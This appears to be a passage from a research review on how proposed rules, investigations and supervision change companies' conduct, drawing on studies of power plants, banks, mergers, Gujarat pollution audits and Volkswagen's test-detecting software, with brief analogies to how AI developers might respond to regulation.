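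Clay and colleagues found a sudden break between plants from before and after 1963, which points to a change in what utilities expected. If newer plants had coped better simply because they were newer, the improvement would have been gradual, with plants from the 1950s doing better than those from the 1940s. The Act itself may explain only part of the change, since it also opened several years of public debate about federal standards. Some of the preparation may have done little for public health, because a taller smokestack spreads the smoke over a wider area, and a site far from a monitor mainly keeps the smoke out of the records.

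This study also shows that a late baseline can hide a law's effect. When Clay and colleagues repeated the analysis using only data from the mid-1960s onward, the effect of the 1970 Act was no longer statistically significant, because utilities had already been preparing for years.

Companies sometimes prepare for rules that are never adopted. In March 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, asked for comments on climate disclosure. A year later it proposed requiring companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, known as Scope 3 emissions. Its final rule, in March 2024, dropped this requirement. The proposal would have exempted smaller companies from Scope 3 reporting, so they make a natural comparison group.

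Carter, Lee and Yu (2025), in *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures*, used customs records to track the imports of 2,189 companies from 2018 to 2023. They expected companies facing the proposed disclosure rule to rely less on foreign suppliers, whose emissions are hard to measure and control. Those companies cut their imports relative to exempt ones. The cuts came mainly from companies with large Scope 3 emissions, companies that had never disclosed emissions voluntarily, and industries that had objected most to the proposal.

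The pandemic and new tariffs came in the same years and could have hit large importers harder than small ones. Carter and colleagues still found the decline when they left out China, when they counted only imports from Canada and Mexico, and when they compared companies just above and just below the size limit for the exemption. In their most convincing check, they found that imports from the companies' own foreign subsidiaries didn't fall. A shipping crisis would have reduced these imports too, but the Scope 3 proposal gave companies no reason to cut them, because a subsidiary's emissions count as the company's own.

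No company could have expected its own imports to change the SEC's plans, so the companies were preparing for a rule rather than trying to prevent one. The European Union and California added to the pressure by working on similar requirements. Companies with operations in both places cut their imports more than the others did.

Economists may tend to study threats that had visible effects, which would make companies look more responsive than they usually are. Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024), in *Follow the Pipeline*, avoided this problem by collecting all 42,934 rules that US federal agencies had listed as under development since 1995. The average rule was under consideration for 29 months. Of those settled by spring 2023, agencies withdrew 30% without issuing a rule.

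Chang and colleagues used software to sort the text of agencies' proposed rules into 100 topics and to measure how much each company discussed each topic in its conference calls with investors. They counted a company as highly exposed if it talked a lot about topics on which agencies had many proposals pending. They then compared each company with itself over time, from 2008 to 2021, allowing for trends in its industry and for the rules already in force.

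When exposure rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change), a company's production costs rose by 0.31% of its assets and its overheads by 0.10%, while its profits fell by 0.1% of assets. These effects are small, but none of the proposals was legally binding yet. The effect of existing rules on costs was only 20 to 30% larger.

Companies seem to ignore proposed rules that are unlikely to be adopted, even when an agency has formally announced them. Chang and colleagues estimated each proposal's chance of adoption from the agency behind it, the year it began, its importance and its length. The half least likely to be adopted had almost no effect on costs or profits.

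Highly exposed companies also invested less in buildings and equipment. Nearly all of this decline came from proposals on subjects that were unusual for the agency making them. When a company can't guess what a rule will require, it has a reason to wait. Utilities in the 1960s didn't know when strict air pollution rules would come, but they could guess that the rules would favor cleaner plants, so they built cleaner plants. A threat may therefore improve conduct only if companies can tell what the future rule will require. An AI developer that can't tell whether a law will require outside audits or limit its computing power might put off spending on either.

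This study calls for caution because exposure isn't random, and a company in trouble may face rising costs and attract regulators' attention at the same time. Accounts also don't show what the extra money bought, which could have been lawyers as easily as safer products. The effect on costs was 30 to 78% smaller for large companies, and most frontier AI developers are large.

### Voluntary programs with no regulator behind them

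In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of tougher laws. A few years later their trade association launched Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on pollution and safety, but the program had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic releases of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, allowing for the size of each plant and the kind of chemicals it made. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. After the program began, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without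 penalties, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

Comparing members with non-members would miss any benefit that reached the whole industry. If non-members copied the codes to keep up, the program could have reduced pollution without members doing better than non-members. But that can't easily explain why members might have done worse. The program may still have worked politically, as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest.

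The drug companies' pledge had no formal penalties either, and companies still kept to a common figure. But anyone could check whether a company had kept its word by looking up its list prices. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a chemical plant follows a code of management practice. AI companies' safety frameworks contain both kinds of promise. Outsiders can check whether a company published a test report, but usually not how carefully its staff did the tests.

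In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, when the Act was already an established law that inspectors enforced. Some of the plants had committed to police their own compliance. These plants were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to keep it if they had a history of violations.

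Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat. This complicates the idea that threats produce restraint, because a company under threat may promise to change without doing so. They think that coercion undermines a company's own motivation to comply. A simpler explanation is that regulators threaten the plants in the worst shape, which would struggle to keep any promise. The study can't fully separate these explanations, since regulators chose which plants to threaten and which to monitor. Either way, a promise made under direct pressure is weaker evidence of what a company will do than one made freely, though monitoring helps in both cases.

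### Should agencies govern by threat?

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defended the use of threats, by which he meant informal warnings, such as letters, press releases and statements of best practice, that tell companies what an agency may punish later. An agency that faces a new technology often doesn't understand it yet. If it writes a binding rule at once, it may get the facts wrong and then be stuck with the rule for years. If it waits, harmful practices may become too profitable to remove. A threat lets the agency influence companies early and still change its mind easily. Wu limited his argument to rapidly changing industries and thought informal methods were much harder to justify in settled ones.

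Frontier AI fits Wu's description well. The credit card episode also supports his view that threats can work quickly, as two issuers announced cuts within days of Bush's remark. But the finding about unusual proposals counts somewhat against him. Companies in new industries will find it hardest to guess what a regulator wants, so a vague threat may lead them to postpone investment instead of behaving better. Wu could answer that a bad rule might do more damage. Chang and colleagues don't settle this, because they compared companies that faced more proposals with companies that faced fewer, and all of those proposals were steps toward formal rules.

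The main objection to such threats, made by Jerry Brito (2014) in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, is that they let officials avoid the checks on ordinary rules. A US agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a draft, take public comments (usually for 30 to 60 days), and consider them. Companies can then challenge the final rule in court. But courts generally review only an agency's final actions, and a warning letter usually isn't one. A company may therefore obey a demand that the agency had no legal power to make, because fighting its regulator would do it more harm than giving in.

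The public can also lose from an informal bargain, because people who wanted a stricter rule get no chance to comment on it and may never learn its terms. When the drug companies settled on 4.2%, no patient group had a formal chance to point out that the figure was higher than inflation.

Agencies don't always follow a threat with a rule, though defenders of threats can argue that they last only until the agency understands the industry well enough to write a proper one. Nathan Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued a draft policy on medical software in 1987, never finalized it, and withdrew it in 2005. A public deadline would help. If an agency had to propose a rule within, say, 18 months or withdraw its warning, companies would know how long the uncertainty could last, and they could challenge any final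 rule in court.

Threats can also push companies toward conduct that another part of the government forbids. The drug companies wanted to coordinate their price increases because the White House was threatening them, but the Justice Department refused to exempt them from antitrust law. AI developers could face the same antitrust problem if they responded to a threat by agreeing with each other to delay new models.

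## Does a pending investigation change conduct before it is decided?

The best evidence that companies behave better during a pending investigation comes from American coal-fired power plants, whose owners had about a year's warning before the government began to sue them. It isn't obvious why companies would do so, since an investigation, unlike a proposed law, usually concerns what they have already done and can't undo.

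### Power plants that expected a lawsuit

Congress set strict pollution limits for new power plants in 1970 and tightened them in 1977. It exempted existing plants, expecting utilities to replace them as they aged. But the exemption gave utilities a reason to keep old plants going, and some generating units from the 1940s ran for years past their planned retirement. Congress had foreseen this problem, so under rules known as New Source Review, an old plant lost its exemption if its owner modified it in a way that increased its pollution.

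New Source Review was binding, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hardly enforced it for two decades. It was unclear exactly what counted as a modification. The law's literal wording covered almost any repair, but the EPA exempted routine maintenance and narrowed the rule further in 1992 after losing a court case to a Wisconsin utility. As late as July 1996, it was promising to make the rules less burdensome.

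In July 1998 the EPA complained in an official notice that utilities were altering their plants without reporting it. That October a trade newspaper reported that the agency had asked boiler makers for records of coal-fired units built since 1930. The first lawsuits came in November 1999, and by the end of 2000 the government had acted against 46 plants. A utility that lost in court could be forced to shut its plant or install equipment costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and could be fined up to $25,000 a day.

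*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) examines how utilities behaved between the EPA's warning and the lawsuits. Keohane and colleagues needed to estimate each plant's risk of being sued as of 1998, using only facts that its owner could no longer change. Comparing the plants that the EPA sued with the others wouldn't have been enough, because no utility knew in 1998 which plants the agency would choose, and some plants may have escaped a suit by cutting their emissions in time.

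They took 249 coal plants with units old enough to be exempt and gave each a score based mostly on its record from 1985 to 1997:

score = b₀ + b₁ × (largest one-year rise in emissions) + b₂ × (total change in emissions) + b₃ × (average investment) + …

The full formula also included the plant's age, size and maintenance spending, the size of its owner, and the harm each ton of its pollution did to people downwind. A probit model converts these scores into probabilities and fits the weights (the b's) to the lawsuits the EPA filed. The chance of a suit rose by about one percentage point for each additional 1,100 tons in a plant's largest yearly increase in sulfur dioxide emissions. The EPA was also more likely to sue plants that were old, had received a lot of investment or belonged to a large company. The harm per ton had no measurable effect on the chance of a suit.

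These probabilities are rough. To catch about 90% of the plants the EPA sued, the model has to flag 88 plants, including 49 that the EPA didn't sue. The method also assumes that utilities in 1998 could guess what would matter to the agency, since the weights come from lawsuits the agency filed later. That seems reasonable for emissions and investment, which the law made relevant.

Keohane and colleagues then looked at monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at about a hundred of the oldest and dirtiest plants. They estimated this equation:

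ln(emissions) = −0.40 × (risk of a suit, from October 1998 until any suit) − 0.20 × (1 if sued, from then on) + 1.15 × ln(electricity generated) + plant effect + month effect

The plant effect removes permanent differences between plants. The month effect removes anything that changed emissions equally at all of them, such as the price of a pollution permit. What remains is a comparison of high-risk and low-risk plants over the same months, much like difference-in-differences. The equation implies these changes from a plant's emissions before October 1998:

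| Plant's situation | Change in emissions |
| --- | --- |
| Risk of 7% (the median plant) | −3% |
| Risk of 28% | −11% |
| Risk of 50% | −18% |
| Risk close to 100% | −33% |
| Already sued | −18% |

Risk varied widely between plants, with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. Each standard deviation of added risk therefore went with a roughly 10% fall in emissions before any suit. That is a large response to a warning, given that emissions from these plants fell by about a third in 1995, the first year of a national program to cut sulfur dioxide.

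Plants with a moderate risk of being sued might respond most, because an owner who is sure to be sued gains nothing by trying to avoid it. Keohane and colleagues tested this, and their estimate suggested that the response weakened at high risk, but it was too imprecise to be sure.

The lawsuits themselves seem to have added little. Emissions at sued plants were 18% below their old level, which is no lower than the equation predicts for a plant with an even chance of being sued. Keohane and colleagues think these plants may already have made their changes. Another possibility is that their owners saw less reason to buy cleaner coal once it could no longer keep them out of court. During the threat, plants more likely to be sued switched to coal with less sulfur, but after the suits the coal at sued plants was no longer measurably cleaner than before October 1998. That estimate is too imprecise,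 though, to rule out that they kept buying cleaner coal.

Something other than the threat of a lawsuit could explain the drop in emissions. Keohane and colleagues reran the analysis as if the threat had come in 1997 and found no effect, so the riskier plants weren't simply getting cleaner all along. But the national sulfur program became stricter in January 2000. If that affected the dirtiest plants most, some of the cuts attributed to fear of a lawsuit would really be due to the program.

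### Did cutting emissions keep plants out of court?

The lawsuits concerned old modifications, which a utility could not undo by burning cleaner coal. But the EPA had far more potential cases than it could bring, so a utility might reasonably hope that the agency would target plants whose emissions were still rising.

Plants that cut their emissions in the year after October 1998 were sued about as often as plants that didn't, which suggests that this hope was mistaken. But the plants most at risk of being sued also made the largest cuts, so this comparison would hide any benefit from cutting.

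Keohane and colleagues therefore looked for changes in emissions unrelated to fear of the EPA. When demand for electricity grows in a state, its power plants burn more coal whatever their owners think about lawsuits. The researchers used only the part of each plant's change in emissions that state demand could explain, and found that plants with larger increases were much more likely to be sued. This fits an endogenous threat, in which a plant can lower its risk of being sued by limiting its emissions.

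This is the weakest of the three main results. State demand was only loosely related to plants' emissions, which can make the estimates unreliable. Demand may also have grown fastest in regions that the EPA wanted to target for other reasons. Still, Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found something similar when they studied a government program that asked companies to cut pollution voluntarily. Their evidence supports the idea that companies joined partly because they expected regulators to be more lenient with them in return.

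Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found some evidence that the risk of New Source Review enforcement also reduced utilities' investment in old plants. They compared plants with and without scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke. Owners of plants that already had scrubbers stood to lose less from a lawsuit, so they had less reason to cut investment.

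Less investment could improve or worsen air quality. A utility might cancel a repair that would have kept a dirty plant running for another decade, or an upgrade that would have let the plant burn less coal. Bushnell and Wolfram found no discernible effect on how efficiently plants used fuel. A company that fears an investigation may avoid whatever would attract the investigator's attention, including some useful work.

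Krumholz, in *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument*, found that the government's settlements caused large further cuts in pollution and reduced local deaths from heart and lung disease. One utility agreed to spend $1.4 billion on pollution controls. Expecting a suit was evidently enough to make plants change the coal they burned, but equipment on that scale came with the settlements.

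### Bread prices near an antitrust case

An investigation of one company can also alarm other companies nearby. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US Justice Department brought a series of cases against bakers for fixing the price of bread. *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (Block, Nold and Sidak, 1978) estimated the markup on white bread in 20 large cities from 1965 to 1976 by comparing its price with the cost of making it.

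When the department filed a case against bakers in one city, markups fell in other cities in the same region. In the bakers' own city, markups fell by more the following year. Block and colleagues measured both effects from the date of filing, regardless of how the case ended.

The researchers were surprised that bakers reacted so strongly, because the official penalties were tiny. Criminal fines averaged 0.31% of a company's annual sales, and no defendant in the cases they examined went to prison. They attribute the reaction to the private lawsuits that a government case invited. A 1966 change in court rules had made it much easier for thousands of customers to sue together, by including them in the group unless they opted out. Settlements in these class actions averaged nearly 3% of the companies' annual sales, and reached almost 20% in one Arizona case.

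The timing supports this explanation. Block and colleagues found no class action against bakers before 1968 and no settlement before 1970. In the early years, a government case had no measurable effect on neighboring cities, and the effect appeared only once class actions were a real threat. But many other things changed between the 1960s and the 1970s, including a period of federal price controls. The enforcement measures also explain less than a tenth of the yearly changes in markups.

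Later research is consistent with this. In a review of the evidence on deterrence, the UK's competition authority reports that action against one company generally lowers prices or margins in the same or similar industries, at least for a while (CMA, 2025, *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement*).

### What companies learn from how cases end

The bakers feared what a case might lead to. If most cases end mildly, companies should learn to worry less when a new one opens. Merger cases offer a way to test this because competition authorities decide many of them, with several possible outcomes.

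*Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros, 2008) uses data on merger control in 28 jurisdictions from 1992 to 2005. An authority can block a merger, clear it, clear it but monitor the company afterwards, or allow it on conditions, such as selling a factory to a competitor.

In their model, companies propose a merger if the expected profit exceeds the cost of preparing it. Suppose a merger is worth 10 if cleared, 6 with conditions and nothing if blocked, and costs 6 to prepare (the numbers are invented). The result depends on which outcomes the conditions replace:

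| What companies expect | Cleared | Conditions | Blocked | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.2 |
| More blocks, fewer conditions | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.4 |
| Conditions instead of blocks | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Conditions instead of clearances | 30% | 40% | 30% | −0.6 |

When an authority negotiates conditions on mergers it would once have blocked, it makes merging more attractive, even though it intervenes just as often.

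Seldeslachts and colleagues found that when an authority blocked 10% more mergers, companies proposed 1.3% to 1.8% fewer the next year. They detected no deterrent effect from conditions or monitoring. In another version of their estimate, each additional block led to at least 43 fewer proposals. That seems too large an effect for one decision, and authorities may block more mergers in years when they are becoming tougher in other ways. The number of proposals also doesn't show whether the mergers that companies abandoned were harmful.

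Other researchers disagree about whether imposing conditions on mergers deters later ones. VoxEU's *Deterrence in EU merger policy* reports that, in European Union data, conditions companies accepted early in a review deterred later mergers, while those they accepted late did not. This may be because companies in a hurry agree to costlier terms. The CMA found no consistent evidence that blocking mergers deters more than imposing conditions.

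The prospect of a review seems to affect companies' behavior even when few reviews end in a block. In December 2000 the United States raised the threshold for advance reporting of mergers from $15 million to $50 million. According to the CMA, Wollmann (2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell from about 150 a year to almost none. Mergers between competitors below the new threshold then rose sharply. Companies had apparently been avoiding deals they expected the authorities to examine.

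### IBM and Microsoft

People often cite two antitrust cases against computer companies as examples of conduct that changed before a verdict. The timing in both is consistent with the case having caused the change, but other explanations also fit.

The Justice Department sued IBM, the dominant computer maker, in January 1969. That June, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of the software and support it had included in the price of its machines. Independent software companies could now compete with products that IBM's customers had seemed to get for free. No court ordered the change, and the government dropped the case in 1982.

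IBM had been considering separate prices before the suit, but it already knew that the government was investigating, so antitrust pressure could still have influenced the decision. Software was also becoming expensive to write and support, and charging for it could bring in money. When IBM began to charge for software, it cut its hardware prices by only 3% and kept including basic operating software with its machines. IBM might well have made the same announcement because of costs alone.

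The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, largely over how it used its Windows operating system against a competing web browser, Netscape. A few months earlier, while under investigation, Microsoft had loosened some restrictive contracts with internet providers. But it still released Windows 98, with its own browser built in, the month after the suit. In July 2001, after an appeals court had upheld the main finding against it, Microsoft let computer makers hide its browser. It had beaten Netscape by then, so it gave up little by making the change.

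Some people also credit the case with making Microsoft too cautious to crush young companies such as Google. Bill Gates, its co-founder, said in 2019 that the case had distracted the company while it was losing the market for phone software. If so, the case weakened Microsoft by taking up its managers' time, which isn't the same as deterring it from breaking the law. Its competitors may also have succeeded because they made better products. No one can observe how Microsoft would have behaved without the lawsuit, so the case's effect on its conduct may never be firmly established.

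### Investigations that nobody hears about

Investors, customers and competitors knew about all of these cases, but most investigations by the SEC, the US securities regulator, begin in secret. For *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2019), Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues obtained records of 12,861 investigations closed between 2000 and 2017, of which 3,948 concerned companies listed on the main American stock exchanges. In an average year the SEC was investigating about a tenth of all listed companies.

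Of those 3,948 investigations, only 19% became public within ten trading days of opening, and 44% by the time they closed, about three years later on average. American companies generally don't have to disclose an investigation unless the SEC takes enforcement action.

Share prices show how little investors knew when an investigation opened. That day, the typical company's shares moved almost exactly with the market. They trailed it by 5.7% after one year and 9.4% after two. Some of that gap probably came from the problems that led the SEC to investigate.

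Executives knew more than investors did. Blackburne and colleagues studied insiders' trading in their own companies' shares when an investigation opened, leaving out cases that soon became public. They found nothing unusual at the average company. But insiders suddenly sold more shares at companies with the most serious problems, such as those that later had to correct their accounts because of fraud. The extra sales were by company officers, not independent directors, and spared the officers large losses.

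These officers may have been reacting to the fraud rather than to the SEC. The timing makes that less likely, because they would have known about a fraud before the investigation opened. Some companies may have quietly fixed their accounts, but Blackburne and colleagues measured share trading and performance rather than misconduct, so their study can't show whether secret investigations made companies more honest.

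### What publicity, specificity and a way out add

Publicity lets an investigation affect companies that aren't its target. Bakers could react to a case in a nearby city because they knew about it, but a company can't react to a competitor's SEC investigation if it is secret. However, announcing every target can weaken the effect. In 1998 utilities knew a crackdown was coming but not which plants the EPA would choose, so even the owners of plants it never sued had a reason to cut emissions. If the EPA had published its list that October, the owners of the other plants might have felt less pressure to do so.

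A specific threat changes conduct more than general alarm does. The median power plant, with a 7% risk of a suit, cut its emissions by about 3%. The larger cuts came at plants whose owners could tell from their own records that they were in danger of being sued. The owners also knew roughly what the EPA objected to. Companies that don't know what a regulator objects to may just put off spending, as they do when agencies propose rules on unfamiliar subjects.

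If a company can avoid a suit by changing its current conduct, it has a reason to do so even when the investigation concerns its past. Utilities couldn't undo their old modifications, but they could burn cleaner coal. Similarly, an AI developer under investigation for an incident may test its next model more carefully if it believes the regulator will take this into account. The drawback of such leniency is that a company may do only enough to become a less likely target.

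Company officers may also be able to protect themselves even if the company changes nothing. At the companies with the worst outcomes in the SEC study, officers could do this by selling shares.

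## Does being watched change conduct, or only what the watcher sees?

Bank supervisors watch large banks all the time, whereas an investigation usually starts with a suspicion and ends with a decision. Supervisors read internal reports, meet managers and question how a bank measures its risks, even when nothing seems wrong. Similar banks follow largely the same written rules, but some get far more attention than others, so researchers can try to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the rules.

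### Banks that get extra attention

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that worry them. The US Federal Reserve spent two to three times as many hours on banks it rated poorly as on those with the best ratings. Supervision would therefore appear to make banks riskier if we simply compared closely watched banks with others.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this problem by using the boundaries of Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve supervises banking groups through twelve districts, whose boundaries reflect where the banks were in 1913. In December 2014, the largest group in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be one of the biggest in its district even if it would be unremarkable in another.

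Rank turns out to matter a lot for attention. The top five banks in each district, together with any bank close in size to the fifth, got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, finances and ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each of these banks with two similar, lower-ranked banks in other districts, and compared them from 1991 to 2014:

| Measure | Closely watched banks compared with their matches |
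| --- | --- |
| Share of loans on which borrowers had fallen badly behind | 25% lower |
| Volatility of earnings | 40% lower |
| Reserves against bad loans | About the same, despite the safer loans |
| Profit | No meaningful difference |
| Growth in loans and assets | No significant difference |

They also estimated that 20% more supervisory hours cut the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9 to 10%, which lowered its risk of failure as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

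The result for bad loans is weaker than the one for earnings. When Hirtle and colleagues allowed for conditions in each district, the average difference in bad loans could have been due to chance, though the lower volatility remained. In that analysis, the closely watched banks also grew 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more slowly. This gap could be due to chance too, but supervision may have slightly slowed their growth.

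The benefit came mainly in bad times. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the two groups looked much more alike when the industry was doing well. Anyone who studied only the boom years might have concluded that the extra supervision achieved little.

Hirtle and colleagues found little sign that closely watched banks were just presenting tidier accounts or moving their risks to where supervisors don't look. These banks made less use of their discretion over how to book losses than other banks did, and earned no more from packaging loans and selling them on. Their share prices also fluctuated less, which suggests that investors thought they really were safer. However, they had promised more credit that customers hadn't yet drawn, which could leave them short of cash if many customers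 drew on it at once.

Rank isn't random, and a bank that dominates its district may differ from its matches in ways the data don't capture. The comparison also leaves out the very largest banks, because no lower-ranked bank resembles them. The researchers worked for the New York Fed, which is a supervisor. But other economists have used different sources of variation, such as a bank's distance from its supervisor's office or the departure of savings bank examiners in 1983. A Liberty Street Economics review of this work reports that more intensively supervised banks had less volatile income.

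### A stricter supervisor under the same rules

In July 2011 the United States abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks called thrifts. Two large thrifts had failed under its notoriously lenient supervision during the financial crisis. All 708 remaining thrifts moved to one of two stricter agencies, whether or not they were in trouble.

The thrifts' reporting changed first. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) found that the share of loans reported as bad, the money set aside for losses and the losses written off all rose relative to other banks, by 20 to 30% of their usual levels. Much of the increase probably came from existing problems that the thrifts had not reported before. One company moved $67 million of loans into lower grades to match its new supervisors' standards. Stricter supervision would have seemed to make the thrifts' lending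 worse, judging by their own figures. Reported AI incidents could likewise rise when a law starts to require reports, even if actual incidents fall.

Thrifts then changed their conduct, replacing more directors and executives. In their formal agreements, the new supervisors more often required better information on borrowers or better systems for rating risk. Thrifts' lending to small businesses rose by about 10% compared with that of other banks in the same counties, without more borrowers falling behind on payments. Granja and Leuz had expected that thrifts might lend less once they had to admit their losses.

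The increase came from well-capitalized thrifts, especially those that had changed their management. Weakly capitalized thrifts cut their small-business lending, so strict supervision can still reduce credit if it is introduced when banks are fragile.

Thrifts may also have increased their business lending because they specialized in home loans, the market at the center of the crisis. Granja and Leuz controlled for each thrift's mortgage lending and found that it explained little of the increase. But the increase was smaller where the new supervisors already oversaw many banks that specialized in mortgages, so some thrifts may have changed their lending partly to suit their supervisors' preferences.

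### What a fine does to other plants

Bank supervisors mostly give their instructions in private. Fines for pollution are public, so they can affect plants that the regulator never visited.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month and exceeded their limits 423 times. Regulators fined them only 24 times, for an average of $48,000.

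In the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state's mills. Nearly all of this was general deterrence. The effect common to every mill was 64%, and adding the extra effect on the fined mill raised the total only to 67%. By the second year, the common effect had shrunk to about 27%. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill.

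The effects are surprisingly large for such small fines. A mill that sees its neighbor fined may react less to the amount than to learning that its regulator is willing to punish. Another explanation is that states fine mills after an unusually bad spell, when violations would have fallen anyway. The timing counts against that, since bad spells lasted about three months and fines came, on average, more than five months after the violation. Still, 24 fines is a small sample for such an estimate.

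The violation data also come from the mills' own reports, so a fine might have led mills to under-report their pollution. Shimshack and Ward reasoned that a mill that usually under-reported would have to report more pollution when an inspector was there to check. They found no such increase, and managers who falsified reports risked prison. But they acknowledged that their test would miss an under-reporting mill that quickly cut its pollution whenever an inspector came. Mills had some chance to do this because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand and purely random inspections were prohibited.

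A fine can also increase pollution elsewhere. In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017) followed several hundred large paper, chemical, oil and steel plants from 1998 to 2006. After a fine, other plants under the same state regulator polluted less, even in different industries. But plants in the same industry and area under a different state's regulator polluted more. They roughly estimate that this increase could cancel as much as 70% of the reduction at the other plants in the fined plant's state.

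They attribute this to competition between plants. Treating waste costs money, and the cost rises with output, so a plant facing stricter enforcement produces less and its competitors produce more. They simulate an industry of ten identical plants in which enforcement becomes 20% stricter at one plant and the others don't expect the same treatment. With the numbers they chose, that plant's emissions fall by 79%, but the other nine raise theirs by about 8% each, so the industry's total falls by only 1%.

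An AI developer that slowed its releases under scrutiny could likewise lose customers to a competitor outside the regulator's reach. The European Union's AI Act limits this risk within Europe because it covers any company that sells there, but a competitor could still win customers in other markets.

### Two experiments in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and very polluted rivers. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them.

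Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that third-party pollution audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the same plants soon afterwards, they found that 29% of the audit readings had falsely shown compliance.

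The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It averaged 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

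Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants became cleaner too. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limits.

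Plants knew their audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters just for the auditor. But that can't easily explain a difference that was still there months later. If plants also cleaned up for the survey, both groups had the same reason to do so. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four at once.

The team ran another experiment with the same regulator at the same time, doubling how often inspectors visited some plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that this increased compliance only slightly.

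The likely reason is that the researchers required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

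Suppose 10 of 100 plants pollute enough for the regulator to punish them (the numbers are invented). Twenty random inspections will find about 2 of them. If the regulator instead inspects 20 of the 25 plants it most suspects, and those 25 include 8 of the 10, it will find about 6. The other plants have little to fear either way, since the regulator rarely punishes modest violations severely.

The two experiments randomized different choices. In the audit experiment, plants could no longer choose who measured them, and the regulator got more accurate figures on plants it already had to audit. The inspection experiment took the choice of which plants to visit away from the regulator, and the extra visits went mostly to plants it had no strong reason to punish. The two approaches could work well together because the regulator had poor information about pollution, and honest audits would help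 it choose where to send inspectors.

### Performing for the watcher

Many American air monitors run only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the schedule in advance, so anyone who wants clean readings knows which days are measured. Satellites pass over every day, so the economist Eric Zou could use their data to compare monitored days with unmonitored ones. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), he found that particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% lower on monitored days.

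The gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal limits. Cities were also more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments, as well as factories, were managing the readings.

A difference of 1.6% can decide whether a city meets a pollution limit. If pollution at ground level follows the same pattern, the monitors understate the true average by about 1.3%. A city with a true average of 12.1 micrograms per cubic meter would record about 11.9 and stay within a limit of 12.

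From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the length of the drive. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The EPA first accused Volkswagen in September 2015, over about 482,000 cars, and the company then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

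The two cases differ so much partly because of who had to cooperate. A city's air depends on thousands of factories and drivers, most of whom don't know that a monitor is running that day. Volkswagen controlled every car through one piece of software, so it could easily switch the emissions controls on for a test. An AI developer is closer to Volkswagen's position because it controls the whole product. If it knows what a test will contain, it can prepare a model for that test without making the model safer in general use.

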